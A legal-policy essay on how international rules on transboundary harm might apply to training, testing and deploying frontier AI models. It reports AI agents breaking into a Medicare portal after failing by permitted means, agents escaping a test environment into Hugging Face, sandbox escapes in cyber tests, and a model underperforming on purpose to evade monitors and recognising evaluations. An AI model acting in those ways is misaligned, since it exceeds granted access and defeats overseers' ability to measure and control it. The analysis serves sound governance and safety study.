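
If a model causes harm during training, testing or internal use, no customer is involved in causing it. These stages overlap, since a company may test a model by giving it the same work its staff would give it. The International Law Commission wrote that the Articles apply to activities "as carried out from time to time". A government that had assessed only the pretraining would therefore have to do another assessment when the company connected the model to the internet for a test or let it operate the company's own systems.

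If a model escaped during training and copied itself to servers in other countries, the State of origin would still be the State where the escape began, just as a fire that spreads from a factory across a border is still a consequence of running the factory. States with copies on their territory might acquire duties of their own once they knew about the copies, but this would not relieve the State of origin of its duties.

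When a customer in Brazil uses a model that runs in Texas, the computation happens in Texas, and the company can cut the customer off. The company is in much the same position as a laboratory that analyses samples for foreign clients, whose work takes place where the laboratory is. The United States is therefore the State of origin if a Brazilian firm asks an agent to compare prices and the agent wrecks a machine in Argentina. If the customer deliberately uses the model to attack Argentina, a sceptic can argue that the dangerous activity is the customer's project in Brazil. The compromise that distinguishes accidents from misuse would also exclude the attack from the United States' duties under the Articles.

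Once a recipient abroad has the weights, the developer may not know how the recipient uses them and cannot switch the copy off. The activity is then the operation of the model in the recipient's country, which is the State of origin for any harm to its neighbours. If the harm stays inside that country, the Articles do not apply to the recipient's activity, because they cover only harm that crosses a border.

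Someone arguing that the Articles apply could answer that the transfer is an activity in the developer's country, and that the harm crosses a border before it reaches the victim. This would make the United States the State of origin for weights published from a server in California. But the harm would have to come from the nature of the transfer, as an explosion comes from the nature of stored shells, and sending a file does no damage by itself.

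The law on companies is no clearer. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's downloadable model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local firm is the more obvious defendant, while the American company's responsibility is unsettled. Tran is writing about liability to victims, which is separate from a government's duty to prevent harm. Still, if courts have not yet settled whether the supplier is responsible, it would be premature to assume that its government is responsible.

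### The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can break into other people's systems before anybody releases it.

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), OpenAI agents researching public health spending gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They had repeatedly failed to get the information by permitted means, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's account in Common Dreams' *Australian Officials Investigating OpenAI's Hacking of Country's Universal Healthcare System Portal* (2026). The agents read non-public files and wrote files to the server.

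Services Australia, which runs the portal, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline as a precaution. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the model was unreleased and that OpenAI said the breach occurred during its evaluation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports from the same hearing that the company had since added precautions to its training environments. Information Age describes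 the agent as internal and lacking the usual safeguards of public models.

These descriptions differ slightly, but all of them place the event before release and in OpenAI's own work rather than a customer's use. The United States would be the State of origin if the agents ran on computers there, which seems likely. The difference between testing and training would matter more to a government that licensed training runs but not evaluations, because its licensing rules would not have covered this incident.

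The Medicare portal was one of several targets. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it.

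Common Dreams reports that in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it learned of the Medicare breach while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack came to light.

The developer and the victim were both American, so if the computers were also in the United States, the attack caused no transboundary harm. But Article 1 covers activities that risk causing such harm, and the attack is still evidence of that risk. Nothing in the reported events suggests that the agents would have stopped at a border, and the agents that reached Medicare in June had crossed one.

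The two incidents are weaker evidence of how large the harm could be. Reading files probably isn't a physical consequence under either interpretation of Article 1, and a statistics portal going offline for a while would hardly count as significant harm. Someone arguing that the Articles apply can use the incidents to show where and when a model may get out of control, but would need evidence of what the model could do after that to show that it might wreck a generator rather than copy a file.

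Australia does not appear to have made any claim against the United States under international law. Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that his government had also joined more than 20 others in backing a call for control of frontier models. FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that rogue agents had also infiltrated American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

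The consequences were slight even under Australian law. According to a press report of 10 November, reposted as HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent had broken no current law. The police had not tested that view because nobody had formally reported a crime. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, but did not publish the review's findings.

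Australia's choice to complain to the company rather than to another government is weak evidence that states owe each other no duty of care over AI testing. A sceptic could treat it as state practice, because a government that believed it was owed such a duty had an obvious occasion to say so. But few governments would begin a legal dispute with a close ally over a breach that their own prime minister called minor.

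A claim would also have been difficult. Australia could have argued that the United States had violated its sovereignty only by attributing the agents' acts to the American government, but as Just Security points out, an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. To argue that the United States had failed to take care, Australia would have needed to show what American officials knew, or should have found out, before June.

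Article 11 offers a more modest option, which is to request notification. The commentary requires such a request to include a documented explanation and to rest on more than a vague fear. In June Australia could have offered little more than a general worry about AI. By October it had OpenAI's own account of what the company's agents had done, which would at least have supported a request for talks about later tests, if the Articles covered those tests.

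The incidents also show that Article 12 would be of little use without a domestic reporting system. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, but its email reached Services Australia only on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. Article 12 requires states to pass on relevant information promptly, but only once they have it, so a government that leaves reporting to the companies may have nothing to pass on. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry lacked "a clear standard for how to report misalignment" in training, evaluation and deployment, according to the news site CTech.

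### Pesticides, hazardous waste and exported weights

Suppose the pesticide factory by the river never leaks but sells its product to farmers overseas, who spray it without protective clothing and fall ill. The factory's government has complied with the Articles if it exercised due care over the factory, because the spraying is an activity in the farmers' country and injures people there.

Governments dealt with such cases in separate trade treaties. The 1998 Rotterdam Convention has more than fifty pesticides and industrial chemicals on its main list. For each one, an importing government can consent, refuse or set conditions, and the exporting government must make its companies comply. A government that bans or severely restricts a chemical at home, even one not on the main list, must also notify the importing country before the first shipment and then once a year. These rules let poor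 countries learn what richer ones already know about a product.

The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste followed scandals such as the one at Koko, Nigeria, where Italian companies had left thousands of drums of toxic waste. Under the convention, the exporting state may not let a shipment start until the importing state has consented in writing and the exporter has a contract for safe disposal. If the shipment cannot be completed as agreed and no safe alternative exists, the exporting state must see that the waste comes back.

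Both treaties give the importing state a veto, which the Articles deny to a neighbouring state. The difference makes sense because an importing state is deciding what may enter its own territory, while a factory's neighbour wants to influence something on another state's soil, and a veto would give it control over that state's economy. States later adopted comparable rules for modified organisms.

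States can write a specific treaty on a hazard that a general duty also covers, so these treaties do not prove that the duty to prevent harm from activities excludes exported goods. For example, the Articles plainly cover factories, and states also wrote a treaty on industrial accidents. The International Law Commission listed treaties on hazardous waste among those that accept the principle of prevention.

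But the content of the treaties does support the sceptic. They cover products that cross borders, and they specify what the exporter must disclose, who may refuse a shipment and what happens to it if it is rejected. The Articles contain none of this. The notice in Article 8 concerns an activity on the State of origin's own territory, and the Articles provide no procedure for telling a foreign government what its citizens are about to buy. Requiring exporters to disclose test results along with the weights would take a new agreement or national export rules.

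Such an agreement could borrow from the Rotterdam Convention. If the United States found that a model gave dangerous help with pathogens and restricted it at home, the agreement could require it to notify other governments before an American company sent them the weights. Under Rotterdam, a country that refuses a listed chemical must also stop producing it for domestic use and stop importing it from anyone else, so that safety does not become an excuse for protecting local companies. Under a similar rule for AI, a government that refused an American model on safety grounds would also have to refuse an equivalent Chinese one.

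**The comparison with waste exports works for a sale to a known customer but not for published weights.** A drum of waste is in one place, and customs officers can send it back. Published weights have no single importing state whose consent the exporter could seek, and returning a copy achieves nothing if the recipient keeps another. Consent also mainly protects the country that gives it. If Brazil accepted a model and somebody there used it to start an epidemic, the disease could kill people in Argentina, whose government had never agreed to the import.

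The two treaties also bind only their parties. China has joined both, while the United States has signed both but ratified neither. Rotterdam's members add a chemical to the main list only by consensus, so a handful of governments have blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos at successive meetings. A list of dangerous models would probably meet the same resistance, and a new model may be obsolete before the next meeting.

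### Weights as a hazardous by-product

An advocate who wants to keep the developer's state responsible after training can also cite the second sentence of Article 12, which requires states to go on exchanging information "even after the activity is terminated", for as long as the states concerned consider appropriate. According to the commentary, this applies when an activity leaves behind "by-products or materials associated with the activity" that need monitoring, such as nuclear waste. In such cases, the commentary adds, the obligations of the State of origin do not end with the activity.

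A frontier training run ends after a few months, but the weights remain, and somebody has to guard them. A thief could steal them years later, or an employee could accidentally connect an abandoned model to the internet. A government that considered its duties finished when training ended would leave these risks unaddressed.

One objection to comparing model weights with reactor waste is that the weights are the company's intended product, whereas the waste is a by-product. Enriched uranium is a better comparison because it is what an enrichment plant is built to produce. When the plant sells it as fuel to a foreign power station, the buyer's government regulates the station.

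The advocate can partly answer the objection by pointing to the wider phrase "materials associated with the activity", which is not limited to waste. Weights that stay in the developer's data centre might count, at least if "materials" can include a file. Weights the developer has sold or published are harder to include, because "leaves behind" most naturally describes something that is still there when the work stops. Even nuclear waste needed its own export rules. The 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste requires the sending state to obtain the receiving state's consent and to satisfy itself that the receiving state can manage the waste safely.

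Article 12 can prolong a state's duties only for an activity that the Articles already cover. If a training run fails the physical-consequences requirement, Article 12 does not apply to it, even if the weights are called a by-product. The duty in Article 12 is also mainly to exchange information. It would not oblige the United States to recall a model, and a recall may be impossible anyway.

The argument is most useful for a model that a company trains and then decides not to release because its tests went badly. If the Articles covered the training run, the American government would have to keep sharing relevant information about how safely the company was storing the model. The government could stop once the company had deleted every copy, an option that doesn't exist for nuclear waste. The advocate might not need Article 12 here, because storing a dangerous model resembles storing shells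 in an ammunition depot and could count as a separate activity.

### A developer, computers and users in three states

Suppose a company in California rents a data centre in Iceland, trains a model there and later offers it to customers in Brazil. During training, the model escapes its sandbox and damages a water-pumping station in Portugal. Assume the damage counts as a physical consequence.

Iceland is the State of origin for the training. The International Law Commission treated territory as "conclusive evidence of jurisdiction", so the company's American nationality does not change this. Iceland would have to authorize the run, ensure that it was assessed and notify Portugal if the assessment showed a risk there.

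Portugal might prefer to deal with the United States, and it has three arguments for doing so. One is that Article 2 defines the State of origin as the state where activities "are planned or are carried out", and the engineers planned this run in California. But "planned" most likely refers to timing rather than to where the planning was done. The main duties apply before an activity starts, so the definition has to cover a project that is still only a plan, and the State of origin is then the state where the project will be carried out.

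Another argument is that the company's staff control the run from California. In the Articles, however, "control" means a state holding power in fact without legal title, as South Africa did when it stayed in Namibia unlawfully. An American company's remote access to a data centre in Iceland does not give the American government that kind of power over it.

Portugal's best argument concerns jurisdiction, which includes any authority that international law allows a state to exercise. States may regulate their own companies abroad to some extent, so the United States could have jurisdiction over the run alongside Iceland. The commentary says that territorial jurisdiction prevails over a competing claim, but that states with concurrent jurisdiction must comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly".

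The commentary does not explain how the two rules fit together. If territorial jurisdiction always displaced every other basis, little concurrent jurisdiction would remain. A sensible reading is that Iceland's rules prevail if they conflict with American ones, while the United States must still do what Iceland cannot. Iceland can inspect the building and cut the power, but the results of earlier tests and the people who understand the model are in California. Joint compliance would require the American government to make the company give Iceland what it needs for its assessment.

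The Commission made one exception to the priority of territory. When a foreign ship passes through a state's coastal waters under the right of innocent passage, the flag state has the duties, because international law limits what the coastal state may do to the ship. Iceland could not rely on this exception to pass its duties to the United States, because it has full legal power over a data centre on its soil, even if few of its officials could assess a frontier model.

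Now suppose that the company splits the same run between Iceland and Canada. In a common arrangement, each site processes different data, and the two keep exchanging corrections so that both hold the same weights. As in the Texas example, each state has duties for the part of the run on its territory, but the hazard is not proportional to the number of chips at each site. Each government might wrongly conclude that its half is too small to matter, so this is a clear case for a joint assessment of the whole run.

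After training, the company serves Brazilian customers from Iceland, and Iceland remains the State of origin for running the model. If the company moves the service to a data centre in São Paulo, Brazil becomes the State of origin. A company could therefore change which government owes the duties by renting computers in another country, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. The new host might be a poor State, from which the Articles expect less.

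Finally, a Brazilian customer obtains the weights, runs the model in Rio de Janeiro and loses control of it, and the model damages a factory in Argentina. Brazil is the State of origin, although it took no part in the training and may never have seen the test results. Argentina can ask Brazil for information and precautions. If the Articles covered the original run, Argentina could also argue that the United States and Iceland should share what they learned during training, but that claim depends on the by-product argument, which is weakest for weights the developer no longer controls.

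## Whether the risk of a training run can be judged in advance

Iceland would have to warn Portugal about the training run in Iceland only if the run carried a risk of significant harm, and someone would have to judge that risk before there was a model to test. Sceptics say this can't be done. Whether they are right depends partly on the law, since the Articles may require less than a precise forecast, and partly on how well developers and governments can predict a new model's capabilities.

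### Probability and magnitude

The risks in Article 2(a) range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission used the word "includes" in the definition because it saw these as parts of a spectrum, so a moderate probability of harm between those two levels can also qualify. Only a very low probability of merely significant harm falls outside the definition.

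The table applies this to three imaginary runs. The figures are invented, and each row assumes that the harm would come through physical consequences.

| Planned run | Probability | Harm abroad | Probability × deaths | Risk under Article 2(a)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sandbox, with access to live systems | 1 in 5 | A hospital's computers fail and 3 patients die | 0.6 | Yes: high probability of significant harm |
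| Model expected to help design pathogens | 1 in 20,000 | An epidemic kills 2 million people | 100 | Yes: low probability of disastrous harm |
| Strong sandbox, no access to live systems | 1 in 20,000 | A hospital's computers fail and 3 patients die | 0.00015 | No: very low probability of merely significant harm |

These answers are judgments, because the Articles contain no numerical cut-off and the Commission did not define "high", "low" or "very low". Nobody can show from the text that a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster is enough while 1 in 2 million is not. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths is a useful check, but it can mislead. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people gives eight expected deaths, more than the weak-sandbox run, and a critic could claim that almost any new technology carries a chance that small.

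Judging by nuclear power, a yearly chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000 can probably still count as a risk under the Articles. Nuclear power is the standard example of an ultrahazardous activity, yet advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency set existing reactors a target of less than one severe core accident in 10,000 years of operation. A large release across a border should be rarer still, because the containment building may hold.

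The weak-sandbox and strong-sandbox runs threaten the same hospital, which suggests that a developer could take a run outside the Articles by improving its precautions. The government would then have no duty under the Articles to check that the precautions stayed in place. The pathogen run does not raise this problem to the same degree, because even if better security made disaster ten times less likely, the risk would still be a low probability of disaster.

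The result also depends on whether a government assesses one run or many. If developers carried out 40 runs a year for five years, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

A government that looked only at single runs would never see that figure.

### The properly informed observer

Whether a training run involves a risk depends on the appreciation of possible harm that a "properly informed observer" had or "ought to have had", but the Commission did not describe this observer. The people who know most about a planned run usually work for the developer and have seen test results that nobody else has. If the observer knew only public information, a company could reduce its government's duties by publishing less. The words "ought to have had" support a wider reading, in which the observer knows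 what a competent inquiry would have found, including in the company's records.

Disagreement among experts about AI has a limited effect on this test, because the observer must appreciate that harm is possible but need not expect it. If one expert puts the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 20,000, both describe a low probability of disaster. The test is harder to apply when a well-informed expert has good reasons to think the chance is practically zero.

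The commentary to Article 3 says that the degree of harm should be foreseeable and that the state must have known, or should have known, of the risk. An advocate would therefore have to describe how the harm could happen and roughly how bad it would be.

Article 3 may require a state to act before the science is certain. Any such requirement probably concerns the measures a state must take once the Articles cover an activity, and does not lower the threshold for covering it. However, the same Article contains the duty to look for hazardous activities, which a state can hardly perform if it waits for certainty.

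### A disagreement about biology

Scientists still disagree about whether AI models help people make pathogens, even after running an experiment, which makes the question a good test of the standard. In 2025 the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on recovering a virus from genetic material. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and 76 to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports that four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

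The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no benefit, but so few participants succeeded that it could not rule out that a model more than doubles a novice's chances. Among participants who completed the study, 80 percent of those with language models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63 percent of those without. This difference was statistically significant, but it covers only one of several tasks and excludes participants who dropped out.

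A later analysis for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND makes the null result less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right DNA fragments for the cloning task, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent implied by the original count.

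Rodriguez and colleagues blame some of the failures on bad advice from the mid-2025 models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They conclude that a new trial might find a larger benefit. But the 41 percent does not measure how much the models helped, because it is not compared with a result from the internet group. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

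Experts interpret this evidence differently. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that security researcher Brendan Walker-Munro distinguishes having the instructions from being able to carry them out. The article adds that the work still takes some expertise, as well as equipment and materials costing tens of thousands of dollars. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological-weapons project by itself.

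Filippa Lentzos of King's College London is more concerned about people who already have the skills. She says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* that AI amplifies their expertise rather than replacing it. A trial with novices cannot measure this danger. The same article reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers tried to use its model Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. In one, they planned mutations that might help a bird flu virus spread among mammals, although legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

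None of these experts claims that the danger is zero. By late 2026, an informed observer would probably have appreciated that a new frontier model could help somebody cause an epidemic. That is enough to show that a disaster is possible, but not to estimate its probability reliably. The observer would have had weaker grounds for this view in March 2026, when the laboratory trial had just reported no benefit and the reanalysis was eight months away.

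### Computation and smaller models

The amount of computation is the easiest thing to know before a run. A government can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the planned duration, and check the estimate against the electricity supply. Several laws therefore use compute thresholds. The commentary modestly supports this approach by listing the size of an operation among the factors that determine how much care a state must take.

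A computation threshold can both miss dangerous training runs and cover runs that are not dangerous. Participants in a December 2025 meeting, summarised in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, warned that better algorithms can produce the same abilities with much less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years, and a threshold set at 10²⁶ would miss it. A fixed threshold would also still cover large models that no longer did anything new.

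A threshold set for general-purpose models could also miss specialised biology models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses do not infect people, but the article notes that a relatively small model trained on good biological data could also design toxins.

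Developers can also train small models first and extrapolate. The usual method relies on a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error to the computation used to train it:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the error, C is the computation and L₀ is the error that no amount of training would remove. The developer estimates L₀, a and b from small runs. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the removable part of the error by about 11 percent.

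This method predicts the error itself well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. But a government cannot infer from an 11 percent lower error whether the model can hack into a power station, and some abilities do not follow the trend. On one reasoning task, earlier models had become worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the pattern. In addition, the equation describes pretraining, whereas much of a current model's skill at hacking comes from reinforcement learning and tools.

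### Results from the previous model

A developer can test its latest model and assume that the next will be somewhat better. Anyone using this method in 2026 would have badly underestimated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with three separate domains and automated defences. AISI did not plant a route through it. A model started with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover the password hash of an administrator in the research domain. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12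 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an infrastructure fault.

The attacks were also cheap. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

A government that had tested only Sol would have seen it fail completely and might have concluded that Sol's successor posed little danger to a well-defended network. AISI made a similar mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

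The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human security team was watching the network. Help Net Security adds that AISI had disabled one Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation, and that an error in the router's settings let the models reach internal services sooner than intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models' new behaviour suggested further abilities.

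The jump also varied too much between tests to yield a simple rule. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, compares Sol and Astra on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how a model will perform.

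Forecasts based on longer trends have still been too low. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long a human would need to complete them, and tracks the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by early 2026 it had shortened the estimate to about five months, according to Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*. Over a year, the length grows by a factor of 2.8 if it doubles every eight months and 5.3 if it doubles every five. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

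The prediction is much easier for a developer that is behind the leaders, because a government could look at what the leaders' finished models already do. In July 2026, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. A similar run also adds less danger, because other models already have the ability, although the weights could not be recalled once published. The runs that matter most are harder to predict because there is no finished model to compare them with.

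### Tests during training

A developer can test a model during development by saving copies of it, called checkpoints. OpenAI tested Astra this way. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

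According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Under OpenAI's own rules, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The designation rested on automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the company suspected that material about those flaws was in the training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments,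 Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

OpenAI defined "Critical", ran many of the tests and decided to apply the label, so it is not an independent finding. However, the label delayed the release, which was commercially inconvenient for OpenAI, and AISI's later results are consistent with it. Irregular found that Astra solved no Elite challenge, which is a reason not to read "Critical" as meaning the model can break into anything.

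A model tested during training may behave differently at a later checkpoint. When AISI retested Mythos Preview on an earlier simulated network, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the previous version, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, if both versions had a 45 percent chance of success per attempt, a gain at least that large would still occur about 13 percent of the time. In the same tests, performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a tester with a small budget may miss an ability that a richer attacker would find.

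A model may also conceal what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the company pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The company also acknowledged that its tests for misbehaviour were limited because the model showed signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

Checkpoint tests come too late for a decision made before any training begins, but a model that has finished pretraining can be tested before reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI delayed a large reinforcement learning run for a future version of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. If a government makes a separate decision about reinforcement learning, it can have direct evidence about the model before the stage when the model starts to act. The tests themselves need a secure sandbox, as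 the Medicare breach showed.

### What people knew about Astra, and when

The strongest evidence about Astra comes from Astra itself, so it could not have informed a decision to begin training it.

| Date | Evidence | Model concerned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its framework for tracking dangerous abilities | None in particular |
| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as "High", one level below Critical, in cybersecurity | An earlier model |
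| April 2026 | AISI sees some of its largest recorded jumps in cyber ability | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | Astra, in development |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Astra, before release |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI reports the Zero Energy results | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

An advocate can argue that the entries up to April were enough to judge the risk. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as one level below Critical, and abilities were growing quickly, so an informed observer ought to have appreciated that a successor might reach Critical. How much of this evidence was available before the run depends on when Astra's training began. If it began in January, only the framework and older test results were available.

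AISI's failed forecast is good evidence that nobody could have put a reliable number on the risk, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have seen the risk. AISI is about as close to a properly informed observer as exists outside the companies, and it expected Zero Energy to last beyond 2026. But a forecast that something probably will not happen is compatible with a real chance that it will.

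### From ability to harm

Even a perfect prediction of a model's abilities would not be a prediction of harm. For the Texas run, an assessor might split the chance of a disaster abroad into four parts, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened: the model gains a dangerous ability (0.5), somebody tries to misuse it or it tries to act outside its limits (0.2), the safeguards fail (0.05) and the attack grows into a disaster (0.02). The result is

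0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

These figures are also invented. If the last three were all wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer would be either 1 in 370 or 1 in 270,000.

The Astra evidence shows why the parts need separate treatment. Astra was far more capable than Sol, but it refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Still, a more capable model could carry less risk than its predecessor if it were sufficiently better behaved and better guarded. A capability designation alone therefore does not establish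 the risk that Article 2(a) requires.

Before the Texas run starts, the American government could know the planned computation, the previous model's results, the company's forecast and the design of the sandbox. An informed observer could use these to describe a plausible route to a disaster and its approximate scale. That is probably enough to establish a low probability of disastrous harm if the company leads the field and the harm meets the physical-consequences requirement. It would not be enough to show that the probability is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 270,000, and the Articles do not settle whether the lower figure would still count as a low probability of disastrous harm.

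## How gene technology, geoengineering and pathogen research were classed

Governments have already had to decide whether new technologies were hazardous when nobody could calculate the risk. They did so in the 1970s for genetic engineering, from about 2008 for schemes to cool the planet, and from 2011 for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. No government seems to have declared any of the three a hazardous activity under the Articles. But all three led to rules about who must ask permission and at what stage, which allow a comparison with AI training.

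### Gene technology

The scientists working on gene technology were the first to class it as hazardous. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with spliced DNA, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins they did not naturally make. Nobody had fallen ill, but the biologists feared that an altered gut bacterium might escape and spread.

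After a conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, issued guidelines for gene technology research in 1976. They required stricter containment for experiments suspected of being more dangerous, and at first forbade a few experiments and any deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

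Successors to those guidelines still apply as a condition of NIH funding. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) opened a consultation on a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce red tape for low-risk work. Institutions must currently report significant accidents within thirty days and some exposures immediately, including any overt or potential exposure in a high-containment laboratory, according to a table of changes by NIH (2026). By comparison, OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

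Permission for laboratory work did not cover field tests, which needed a separate decision. In 1984 an American court blocked the first planned outdoor test of modified bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved it without properly assessing the environmental effects. Researchers sprayed the bacteria in 1987, after further review.

#### From national permits to consent for imports

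The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity deals with modified organisms in general terms and does not require a licence for research. Its parties must have some means of controlling the risks of modified organisms likely to harm biodiversity. As far as possible, they must also assess projects likely to cause significant damage, promote consultation with states whose biodiversity is at risk, and warn other states immediately of imminent or grave danger. A government must ensure that a country receiving a modified organism gets the available information about the harm the organism could do.

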